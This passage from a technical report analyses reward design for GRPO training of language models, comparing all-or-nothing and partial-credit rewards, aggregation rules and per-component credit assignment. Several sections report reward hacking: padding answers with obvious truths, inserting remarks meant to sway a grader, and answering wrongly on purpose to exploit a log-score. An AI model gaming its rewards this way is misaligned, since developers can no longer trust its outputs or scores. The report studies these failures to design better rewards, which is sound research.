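Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can make success common enough to learn from, because small improvements in each component compound. With 20 components, raising the accuracy of each from 80% to 90% lowers the share of uninformative groups of eight from 91% to 35%, and raising it to 95% lowers the share to 3%. Razin and colleagues found that fine-tuning first worked better than a higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature (which controls how random the outputs are) or a bonus for varied outputs. On some datasets it needed few examples. Fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts let the later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

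Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, used such a warm-up with a reward that really was all-or-nothing. Their models translated instructions and questions into structured sequences, such as turning "jump twice and turn left" into two jump commands followed by a left turn. The reward was 1 only if the whole sequence matched the reference. A second version gave partial credit for using the right elements and for arranging them in the right pattern. Fu and Liu trained two models with groups of eight and tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar combinations, averaging each result over three runs. The all-or-nothing reward beat supervised fine-tuning in all 16 comparisons and partial credit in nine of them.

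Yuan and colleagues call the failure of binary rewards structural and predict it for any task with several required components if the model can't reliably produce all of them at once. Fu and Liu's results are hard to reconcile with such a broad prediction. However, these results don't show that an all-or-nothing reward would work no matter how low the success rate is. Accuracy on the test sets was as low as 12% before reinforcement learning, but the models probably did much better on the familiar combinations used in training. Fu and Liu also report that training was unstable without the warm-up.

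A developer can also begin with easier prompts. In code review, the model could train on program changes with five things to check before changes with twenty. At 80% accuracy per component, only 4% of the groups for the shorter reviews would be uninformative at first, and what the model learns from the rest may raise its accuracy before the longer reviews begin. Prompts can be too easy, though, because a group is also uninformative when every response is entirely right. He et al. found the fewest uninformative groups at intermediate difficulty.

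Another remedy, used in *DAPO* (2025), is to discard uninformative groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full. This step, called dynamic sampling, was the last of several changes to GRPO, and it raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *DAPO* reports that the model reached the same performance in less time even with the extra sampling, because the longest outputs determine how long generation takes.

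Replacing discarded groups takes much more sampling when success is rare. With 10 components the program would need to sample about 1.7 groups for each one it keeps, but with 20 it would need about 11, or 90 outputs. In a comparison by He and colleagues with three random seeds, dynamic sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.0% to 68.3% but generated 1.8 times as many outputs. Dropping the uninformative groups without replacing them reached 67.1% with no extra outputs.

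Two other papers are more critical of dynamic sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that it held back a model after accuracy peaked at about step 75. The paper suggests that the method may remove the correct outputs from a group and leave only inferior ones, but *DAPO* discards whole groups, so the experiment may have tested something different. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling amplifies the average advantage of incorrect outputs much more than that of correct ones. A correct output on a hard prompt is almost always in a mixed group already, so filtering changes little for it. Most incorrect outputs are in groups that filtering removes, so the average advantage of those that remain is much larger, by a factor of about 13 in the 20-component case. The paper concludes that the model learns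 mainly to avoid its past errors and less to repeat its rare successes.

Some methods try to learn from prompts on which every output fails. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a program that samples in stages and stops once it has a correct output. If every attempt fails, it replaces one with a correct output from earlier in training, if it has one. A method from He and colleagues instead adds imaginary rewards when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. If eight outputs all score 0 and the program adds one imaginary reward of 0.1, each real output gets an advantage of −0.35. This makes all eight less likely without indicating which was closest to correct. Even so, the method reached 74.1% in the comparison where dynamic sampling reached 68.3%.

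A binary reward can fail on outputs with many components, but a developer can try several ways to prevent this before resorting to component scores. These remedies address only the lack of successes and don't fix a reward that ignores some components.

### Proposition 2

Yuan and colleagues' Proposition 2 is meant to guarantee that component scoring avoids the problem. The reward is a weighted sum of component scores, and the variance of such a sum is

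$$\text{Var}(R) = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \,\text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

where i and j each run over all the components and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two scores tend to rise together. The covariance of a score with itself is its variance. If one score varies and is uncorrelated with the rest, the total must vary too. That much is correct. The paper makes a broader claim as well, that the total can be constant only if the components are perfectly anti-correlated or none of them varies. This is false for three or more components if it refers to pairs of components. If each of eight code reviews gets exactly two of three findings right, but not always the same two, every total is 2/3 and the group is uninformative. When each finding is equally likely to be the wrong one, the correlation between any two findings is only −0.5.

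The guarantee also covers only the variance over everything the model might write, so a particular group of eight outputs can still all get the same reward by chance. The binary reward meets the same standard, because its variance at q = 0.37 is 0.23. The format errors that Yuan and colleagues rely on to keep the total varying had almost disappeared by about step 150, so any later variation had to come from other components.

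Even a large variance in reward doesn't show that the update improves the model. Rewards chosen by rolling dice would vary widely, and GRPO would turn them into advantages of normal size and make some outputs more likely for no reason. Yuan and colleagues' estimates give a more realistic example, with a reward of about 0.63 for a report with good reasoning and the wrong label, and 0.28 for one with poor reasoning and the correct label. In a group with four of each, the mean is 0.455 and the standard deviation is 0.175, so every report with the wrong label gets an advantage of +1 and every report with the correct label gets −1. Whether that update improves the model depends on whether the reasoning in the reports with the wrong label is really better, which the variance doesn't measure.

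A reward can rank every output correctly and still slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, where outputs have no features in common, the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage (here its reward minus the average reward, not divided by the standard deviation). Suppose a partly correct output earns 0.6 and has probability 0.50, a perfect one earns 1 and has probability 0.01, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.31. The partly correct output's score grows at 0.50 × 0.29 = 0.145 and the perfect one's at 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007, about 21 times more slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around such mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. They also found in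 experiments that partial credit can hurt when the model starts out much more likely to be partly right than fully right.

An output with 20 components fits that description, since at 80% accuracy per component nearly 99% of outputs contain at least one error. Partial credit therefore carries this risk under the same conditions that make outputs rarely earn an all-or-nothing reward. The risk may be smaller in practice than in the simplest case, because a partly correct code review shares most of its findings with a perfect one, and making the partly correct review more likely can also make the perfect one more likely.

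## When partial credit helps and when it misleads

Partial credit breaks ties between outputs in a group, and the model then learns from the resulting ranking. Both the ranking and how strongly training pushes on each component depend on the aggregation rule. As before, calculations with no named source are original to this report.

### Five aggregation rules

In the review of the payment page, treat each of the three findings as one component and the recommendation as a fourth. The common rules for combining their scores are:

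- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The SEVA reward works this way.
- A product multiplies the scores together, so a single 0 makes the whole reward 0.
- A minimum takes the lowest score as the reward.
- A gate gives 0 unless one chosen component is correct, and otherwise gives the score for the rest.
- F1 combines the share of reported findings that are real with the share of real faults that the review reports. With t correct findings, i invented ones and m missed faults, it equals 2t / (2t + i + m).

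These rules disagree about three possible reviews. The weighted sum here has four equal weights, and the gate depends on the recommendation.

| Review | Weighted sum | Product or minimum | Gate | F1 of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three faults found, wrong recommendation | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One fault found, right recommendation | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Three faults found, three invented, right recommendation | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

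Every rule except F1 gives full marks to the review with three invented faults, because those rules check only for things that a good review should contain. A designer who prefers one of them has to add a component that checks that no faults were invented. The weighted sum also ranks the first review above the second, although a programmer who followed the first review's recommendation would release the faulty payment page.

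When every score is 0 or 1, the product and the minimum give the same all-or-nothing reward, but they differ for graded scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.73, the product 0.36 and the minimum 0.5. Raising any one score by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the average. If that score is the weakest, the product rises by 0.07 and the minimum by 0.1. If it is the strongest, the product rises by 0.04 and the minimum doesn't change.

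### How hard each rule pushes

Suppose an output has two components, and the model gets one right 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, independently. In the simplest model of training, each success rate p depends on its own adjustable number z, called a logit, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As z increases, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both components.

With equal weights, the expected weighted sum is 0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂, which pushes each logit up at a rate of 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. The expected all-or-nothing reward is p₁p₂, which pushes the strong component's logit up at 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the weak one's at 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081. The all-or-nothing reward therefore pushes the weak component nine times as hard as the strong one, and almost twice as hard as the sum does. This is because fixing the weak component usually completes the output, while fixing the strong one usually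 does not.

For any number of independent components, the two rates are

$$\text{sum: } w_i\,p_i(1-p_i) \qquad\qquad \text{product: } p_i(1-p_i)\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

A weighted-sum reward and an all-or-nothing reward differ only in how they scale the training signal for each component. The weighted sum scales it by the component's weight, while the all-or-nothing reward scales it by the probability that all the other components are right. The all-or-nothing reward therefore gives a stronger signal for any component where that probability exceeds the weight.

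An all-or-nothing reward gives a much weaker gradient than partial credit when an output has many weak components. With five components, each right 30% of the time, the gradient with respect to each component's success probability is 1/5 = 0.2 if the reward averages their scores and 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 if it multiplies them, about 25 times weaker. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would reduce the gap to a factor of about six in very large groups. But 98% of groups of eight contain no perfect output, so the all-or-nothing reward gives them no gradient at all. If all components have the same success rate, the product's gradient, before GRPO's division, overtakes the average's at 67% for five components and 85% for twenty. An all-or-nothing reward therefore works poorly early in training on a hard task but well near the end.

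A gate, which gives credit for the other components only if one key component is correct, is a compromise between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring. It scales the training signal for the other components by the chance of passing the gate. If the gate is a correct recommendation, the findings keep 90% of their training signal when the recommendation is right 90% of the time, but only 10% when it is right 10% of the time.

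### When a half-right output is a trap

In this calculation, partial credit never stops the model from improving the weaker component. The calculation assumes that each component has its own logit, so getting better at one part doesn't make the model worse at the other. Shang and colleagues' theorem that training can stall around mediocre outputs instead assumes that whole outputs are unrelated options, so a half-right output competes with a fully right one for probability.

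The theorem compares two training runs that start from the same model. One gives a mediocre output its true, middling reward, and the other wrongly gives it the lowest reward. If the best output starts with a small probability π, the run with the true reward takes time at least on the order of π^(−14/13) to get close to the best reward, while the run with the wrong reward takes at most on the order of π^(−1). Making the best output a million times rarer at the start raises the guaranteed ratio between the two times by a factor of only about 2.9.

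The run with the true reward is slower even though its rewards vary more at the start. The variance collapses later, when the model has put nearly all its probability on the mediocre output. This is a problem for the variance argument in the SEVA paper, because a designer who chose the reward with the larger initial variance would get the slower run.

How much the trap matters depends on how similarly the model represents the mediocre output and the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that if the representations are opposed, the delay is even longer and the model may never reach the best output. If they are similar, the pull towards the mediocre output need not hinder progress towards the best one, and if they are extremely similar, partial credit may even be necessary.

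The same paper tests the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using GRPO. Within each dataset, every prompt ends with the same two formatting rules, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gives 0.5 for each rule the response follows, and the other gives 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. In a dataset where the model initially followed one rule much more often than the other, it learned only the easier rule with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two rules were about equally hard at first, both rewards worked.

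Partial credit can create uninformative groups of its own. Once the model always follows the easy rule but rarely follows the hard one, nearly every response gets 0.5. If it follows the hard rule 1% of the time, every response gets 0.5 in 92% of groups of eight. Partial credit then provides no more feedback than the all-or-nothing reward.

The starting success rates don't determine which reward is better, though. In other runs with a large initial gap between the two rules, Shang and colleagues found that the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. They advise choosing the reward based on the task and what the model can already do, because partial credit can help or hurt.

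### Direct comparisons on structured outputs

The all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards performed most similarly on Fu and Liu's translation tasks. The all-or-nothing reward won nine of the 16 comparisons, but partial credit had the higher average over the eight test sets, by 0.7 points for a Llama model and 0.5 for a Qwen model. Most of partial credit's lead with Llama came from one test, in which the commands call for longer action sequences than those in training. Llama's accuracy on that test was 11.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 18.5% with the all-or-nothing reward and 23.4% with partial credit. This fits the calculation above, in which partial credit has the advantage when complete success is rare. Qwen's results on the same test don't fit it, because the all-or-nothing reward scored slightly higher, 22.7% against 21.8%.

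A wrong answer can get full marks on both parts of the partial-credit reward, because the score for actions ignores their order and the score for patterns ignores which action is which. For "jump twice and turn left", two left turns and then a jump get the same score as the correct answer. Neither score penalizes extra actions at the end.

Component scores can be much higher than the share of outputs that are entirely right. On the long commands, Llama's outputs with partial credit scored 98% for their actions and 92% for their pattern, but only 23% were entirely right. Even so, using either score as the only reward led to higher accuracy (21.0% for actions and 22.1% for patterns) than the all-or-nothing reward.

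Fu and Liu also gave each model ten attempts per command and counted a success if any attempt was right. By that measure, all three versions of Llama reached about 24%, including the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to produce on its first attempt what it could already produce within ten. Partial credit closed almost all of the gap between first-attempt and ten-attempt success, while the all-or-nothing reward closed a little over half of it.

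*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) provides much weaker evidence for strict rewards. Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A reward for the correct answer, with a small bonus for format, led to 40% accuracy, compared with 28% for a continuous reward and 33% for each of two schedules that moved gradually from one reward to the other. The continuous reward gave credit for wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, for text to which the model assigned high probability, for agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and for surface features such as length and mathematical symbols. Most of these are poor substitutes for correctness.

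The test had only 100 problems and each reward had one 200-step run, so chance could explain the gap. According to the abstract, the mixed schedules also made training faster and more stable, but in the results table the continuous reward is the most stable and reaches its best accuracy just as early. All four accuracies are also oddly low. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of factual accuracy, reports 91.1% on the same problems for Qwen3-4B with no further training.

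The weights in a weighted-sum reward can have surprising effects. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts in a standard notation. An automatic evaluation with 38 measures scored each flowchart for correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. The experiment combined six rewards, two models, two starting points and two ways of generating text into 48 configurations, each tested on 105 descriptions.

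Equal weights consistently did better than weights that favoured one kind of quality. Giving one kind extra weight did not improve it and sometimes made the model produce only a narrow range of poor flowcharts. This may be because a score's influence on the ranking within a group depends on its spread as well as its weight. A score with weight 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.02 moves the total by about 0.012, while a score with weight 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it by about 0.02.

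The six rewards also differed in whether they gave 0 or a negative reward to outputs that the program couldn't convert into a flowchart. The negative reward was essential for Qwen 2.5 but made no measurable difference for Llama 3.1. Rombach and colleagues think it kept Qwen from settling on a single template. The researchers conclude that their findings apply to any structured output with several automatic measures of quality, which is a bold claim given that they tested one task and the two models already needed different designs for it. All six rewards use the quality scores, so the experiment compares ways of combining component scores and can't show whether a binary reward would have done worse.

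### Counter-evidence from instruction following

The clearest result in favour of an all-or-nothing reward comes from Meta's *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,645 conversations, each ending in a request with a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average. For a request about hiking trails, for example, the criteria include the number of hikes, the format of the headings and the order of the list. A response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion.

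They then trained Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards. For all three, a grader model fine-tuned on human judgments marked each criterion as met or not met. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 if the response met every criterion, the fractional reward was the share of criteria it met, and the hybrid was the average of the two.

| Training | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
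|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid reward | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional reward | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The figures are percentages of responses that meet every criterion. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from an application's developer. The hybrid average of 55.7 is wrong, because it repeats the first figure in its row, and the row's three figures average 52.8. With the corrected average, the hybrid ranks last of the three rewards instead of second.

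The averages also obscure differences between instruction types. The fractional reward beat the next-best reward by eight points on instructions from earlier turns, but on complex instructions it left the model almost 11 points worse than before training. The paper doesn't explain this difference or mention repeated runs, so some of it may be noise.

The gradient calculation suggests why the all-or-nothing reward could work here. If the criteria were independent, a model that meets all of them 51% of the time would meet each one about 92% of the time. For any one criterion, the chance of meeting all the others would then be about 0.56, while the criterion's weight in the fractional reward is about 0.13. By this estimate, the all-or-nothing reward gives each criterion a gradient about four times as large. The 51% success rate comes from the benchmark, and the training prompts may have been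 easier or harder.

He, Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the all-or-nothing reward matches the benchmark, which also requires a response to meet every criterion. This is plausible, and it limits what can be concluded from the result, because the comparison doesn't include the share of criteria that each model met. The second explanation, that the fractional reward picks up more noise from the grader's mistakes on single criteria, is doubtful. If the grader wrongly rejected 5% of the criteria that a response met, a perfect response to seven criteria would still average 0.95 under the fractional reward, but under the all-or-nothing reward it would get 1 only 70% of the time and 0 otherwise.

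The experiment contradicts the claim that the reward needs more than two values, but not the claim that the grader should score each component separately. The successful run scored the components separately and then multiplied the marks, so failing any criterion reduced the reward to zero. This helped when the model began adding remarks that could sway the grader, such as "all instructions are followed". The developers added a criterion against such remarks. Breaking it removes the whole reward, whereas under the fractional reward it would remove about an eighth.

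### Counter-evidence from factual answers

Chen and colleagues tested a strict reward on long factual answers, where the components are the separate claims that an answer makes. Their binary reward is 1 if a grader model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 if it finds any. They compared it with VeriScore, which extracts each checkable claim and gives the share that the documents support. Both rewards trained Qwen3 models with GRPO. The results for the version with eight billion parameters, in percent, were:

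| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The binary and fractional rewards reduced wrong claims in long answers by similar amounts, but the fractional reward made the answers much less useful as measured by AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge general answer quality. In the four-billion-parameter model, the binary reward had a clearer lead on wrong claims, with 37.7% against 46.9% for the fractional reward.

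A model can easily raise its share of correct claims by adding obvious truths. An answer with six supported claims out of nine scores 0.67. Adding three obvious truths raises the score to 9/12, or 0.75, without correcting anything. The binary reward stays at 0 until the false claims are gone. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore drifted towards vague, high-level statements, and they list adding true but irrelevant statements as another way to exploit the score.

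The binary reward has the opposite weakness. Each additional claim risks an error and cannot raise the reward, so the safest answer contains almost no claims. GRPO's penalty for drifting away from the original model guards against this. With a weak penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. In the successful run, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly learned to leave out incorrect claims. On short trivia questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%.

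Part of the advantage on short answers comes from accepting "I don't know", which gets a reward of 1 because it contradicts no document. The two graders also differ in method as well as in the number of values they give, since one reads the whole answer at once and the other checks claims one by one. Further runs partly separate these factors. When the same whole-answer grader gave a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the grader's bias toward certain styles, which is evidence that two values work better than eleven. But turning VeriScore into a binary reward, with 1 for any score above 0.5, still damaged the general quality of the answers. That threshold lets an answer pass with almost half its claims unsupported, so this run tested only a lenient binary reward.

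### What a partly correct output is worth

The results differ because a partly correct output has partial value in some tasks and not in others. Suppose a developer could end up with either of two models for a task with five components. One gets each component right 80% of the time, independently. The other gets all five right on half the prompts and two right on the rest. The first model gets 80% of the components right and produces a perfect output 33% of the time. The second gets 70% of the components right and produces a perfect output 50% of the time. A weighted-sum reward favours the first model, and an all-or-nothing reward favours the second.

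Which model is better depends on what the user needs. A database query with one wrong condition returns the wrong data, so four correct conditions out of five don't help, and the second model is better. Fu and Liu set tasks of this kind, and the *AdvancedIF* benchmark scores responses as if its tasks were of this kind too. A code review that finds two of three faults lets the programmer repair two of them, so the first model is better, but an all-or-nothing reward would give that review the same score as a blank page.

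The value of one part can also depend on whether another is correct. A treatment plan for the wrong disease is useless or harmful, however well it fits that disease, but a correct diagnosis with an incomplete plan is still useful. Gating the reward on the diagnosis, so that the plan earns partial credit only if the diagnosis is correct, fits this structure better than adding or multiplying the two scores.

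Factual answers seem to be an exception to the rule, because the binary reward that Chen and colleagues used worked even though a biography with one false claim still informs the reader. That reward penalizes errors but not omissions, so the model can always turn a partly wrong biography into a shorter correct one, which keeps most of the value and removes the harm. An all-or-nothing reward for code review that required all three faults would not let the model earn credit by omitting what it got wrong. A reward that penalized only invented findings would, but it would also give full marks to a review with no findings.

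Even when a partly correct output has no value, training may need partial credit at first if the model almost never produces a perfect output. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment on such a task in which starting with partial credit and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The partial credit makes perfect outputs common enough to learn from, and the developer withdraws it before the model can converge on outputs that are only partly right.

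## Sending each score to the part that earned it

Ordinary GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole output, whatever rule combines the component scores. Suppose eight reviews of the payment page get 14 of their 24 findings right, and only four of the eight get the finding about the database query right. With equal weights, the average reward is 14/24, or 0.58. A review that gets only the database finding right earns 0.33. Its advantage is negative, so training makes that correct finding less likely. A review that gets the database finding wrong and the other two right earns 0.67, which is above the average, so training makes its mistake more likely.

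*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cross-component credit misassignment" for cases where the advantage of the whole output and the advantage calculated from one component's scores alone have opposite signs.

### How often the signs disagree

Suppose an output has K component scores that are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each with variance σ². The reward is their sum. The covariance between one score and the total is σ², because the other scores contribute nothing to it, and the standard deviation of the total is σ√K. The correlation between the score and the total is therefore

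$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma \cdot \sigma\sqrt{K}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

The probability of opposite signs follows from a picture. Take a random point in the plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and two lines through the origin that meet at an angle θ. The point's positions along the two lines behave like two normal variables with correlation cos θ. They have opposite signs when the point lies in either of two wedges of angle θ, out of a full turn of 2π, so

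$$P(\text{opposite signs}) = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\arccos(1/\sqrt{K})}{\pi}$$

| Components | Correlation with the total | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 43% |

With ten components, the update pushes a given component the wrong way in 40% of outputs, compared with 50% if the direction were random. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, but neither step changes the correlation, so these percentages stay the same.

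Real scores are often 0 or 1 and rarely independent, so the table is only a guide. If good findings tend to occur together, the total reflects each of them more accurately. With ten components and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the share of opposite signs falls from 40% to 29%. When the weights are unequal, the total is least accurate for the components with the lowest weights. In the product task that Li and colleagues study, three scores have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the scores were independent and equally variable, the share of opposite signs would be 27% for each of the first two and 39% for the third.

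### Noise that averages out

If the other components are independent of this one, the average update is the same as if this component had received only its own score, even though the push is wrong in 40% of outputs. The other components' scores push its tokens up as often as down, so over many outputs these pushes cancel. However, the average update takes more outputs to estimate.

In a simple model, each component's score is an independent normal variable with variance 1, and training adjusts its mean. Each output gives one estimate of the right adjustment, calculated by multiplying the reward's deviation from its average by the score's deviation from its average. If the reward is the component's own score, the estimate has mean 1 and variance 2. If the reward is the sum of K such scores, the mean is still 1 but the variance is K + 1. Training on the sum therefore takes (K + 1)/2 times as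 many outputs to reach the same precision, which is 3 times as many for five components and 5.5 times as many for ten.

When components are independent, credit placement therefore affects only how many samples training needs, and a developer with enough samples can do without it. The methods below try to reduce that number, and they differ in how they decide which tokens a score belongs to.

### Normalizing each score first

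The most conservative change still applies one number to every token in an output. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes that number by calculating a separate advantage for each score within the group, adding these advantages together and rescaling the sums across the whole batch.

The argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information when it normalizes a total. Suppose a group has two outputs, each with two scores of 0 or 1. The totals could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71 with the sample standard deviation, although the better output in the second group is better on both scores. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

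Liu, Dong and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from some groups in which all the totals are equal. In their example, three outputs get 1, 1 and 0 for the first score and 0, 0 and 1 for the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three outputs an advantage of zero. GDPO's advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first score and the negatives of these for the second. They cancel when added, so the model can learn from this group only if the two advantages go to different tokens.

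Separate normalization also changes how much each component counts. If a share s of the group gets a component right, the gap between the advantages for right and wrong is 1/√(s(1 − s)). In a group of eight, the gap is 2.0 when four outputs are right and 3.0 when one or seven are. A component that all but one output gets right or wrong therefore counts about 1.5 times as much as one that splits the group evenly.

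In five runs training a small model to call software tools, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. It also raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another. These gains are useful, but they don't show that GDPO reduces misassignment. GDPO still adds the separately normalized scores into one total, and with K independent scores, that total disagrees with each of them at the rates in the table above.

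### Scores for marked stretches of text

Feedback on parts of an output predates GRPO. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained models to write long answers using three kinds of reward. The first scored parts of sentences for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, the second scored sentences for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. The paper used Proximal Policy Optimization, whose second model provides a ready-made way to handle rewards that arrive partway through an output, and GRPO has no equivalent.

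*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) adds such rewards to GRPO. The model solves a mathematics problem in one block, then analyses its solution in a second block and states its confidence that the answer is correct. The first block's advantage is based on whether the answer is correct, and the second block's on the Brier score, −(q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each advantage applies only to its own block, and the method averages over the tokens in each block so that a long solution doesn't outweigh a short statement of confidence.

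The second block needs a different baseline from the first. All outputs in a group start from the same prompt, but each confidence statement follows a different solution, and some solutions make a good score easier to get. Suppose the model tends to be confident, and a group has these four outputs:

| Solution | Confidence | Reward | Advantage, shared baseline | Advantage, separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
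| Correct | 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.195 | +0.06 |
| Correct | 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.075 | −0.06 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.015 | +0.12 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | −0.49 | −0.255 | −0.12 |

With the group average as the baseline, the update discourages the third statement, although it is the more cautious of the two that follow a wrong solution. It also encourages the second, which is too cautious. Comparing confidence statements only with others that follow a solution of the same kind, correct or wrong, fixes this. Pavlenko and colleagues tested this by sampling 32 confidence statements after each of many fixed solutions to 100 problems, which gives a good estimate of the true baseline. The separate baselines came closest to it. They work less well in small groups, because if only one solution is correct, its confidence statement is compared only with itself and gets an advantage of zero.

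In training, the method performed about as well as RLCR, an earlier method that adds the two scores together and spreads the total over all tokens. A developer can therefore sometimes get the benefit of sending each score to its own part by designing a better sum. RLCR's reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and q is the model's stated probability of being correct. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states that probability honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the goals of accuracy and honest confidence don't conflict.

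Pavlenko and colleagues report that ordinary GRPO can perform markedly worse when a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, and the same calculation suggests why. For a stated confidence q, the logarithmic score is ln q if the answer is correct and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. With correctness and confidence weighted equally, a model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence has an expected total of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 gets 0. The deliberate mistake earns more on average whenever an honest model's chance of a correct answer is below about 65%. Sending each score only to the tokens that earned it removes this incentive, because the reward for the solution's tokens then depends only on whether the answer is correct.

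### Scores for the tokens of a component

The tokens that make up one part of an output can be scattered. *CSPO* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn pictures of tables into LaTeX typesetting code. In that code, column alignment is set by a few letters near the top, while the commands for horizontal lines are spread between the rows. A parser sorts the tokens into seven components, and GPT-4o marks each component 1 or 0 against the original code. GRPO's formula then turns each component's marks into advantages that apply only to that component's tokens. Another reward, for overall similarity and for code that compiles, applies to every token.

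The most important comparison here is with a run in the same experiment that added the same scores into one total. The figures are the percentage of 4,000 test tables that compiled and were right in structure, content and style.

| Training of the three-billion-parameter model | Fully correct tables |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.8 |
| GRPO with the overall reward | 42.0 |
| GRPO with overall and component scores added together | 42.2 |
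| Component scores on their own tokens, no overall reward | 44.7 |
| Component scores on their own tokens, plus the overall reward | 45.2 |

Scoring each component and adding up the scores gained 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Assigning each score to the tokens that earned it gained another 3.0 points. With 4,000 test tables, the choice of test items is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although a second training run might have produced a different gap. The gap is also not an artefact of using GPT-4o as both grader and judge, since the lead over ordinary GRPO was between 3.4 and 3.9 points with three other judges.

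This is the best evidence for reading the SEVA principle as a claim about placement, and it fits the other readings poorly. Component measurement alone had almost no effect, and a finer scale didn't help either. When Yang, Lan and colleagues had the grader rate each component from 0 to 3 instead of marking it right or wrong, the share of fully correct tables fell slightly, from 45.2% to 44.4%. Removing the scores for content (captions and cells) left the share at 45.2%.

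The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of placement. CSPO also normalizes each score separately, as GDPO does, and multiplies each component's advantage by the length of the output divided by the length of the component. For ten tokens of alignment code in a 500-token table, that multiplier is 50. A run with separate normalization but no placement would show how much of the 3.0 points comes from each change.

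### A model that finds the tokens

A parser can find the column alignment in a table but not the words that make a letter sound friendly. *Rubrics to Tokens* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to find such words. Given a criterion and a response, this model rates each token's relevance to the criterion from 0 to 1. Its training examples include responses that a language model rewrote to break one criterion with as few changes as possible, so that the second model learns to detect small differences. Another language model labelled the relevant passages.

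During reinforcement learning, a token's reward for a criterion is its relevance to that criterion if the response meets it, and the negative of that relevance if it doesn't. The program normalizes these rewards within the response, averages them over the criteria, and adds half the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

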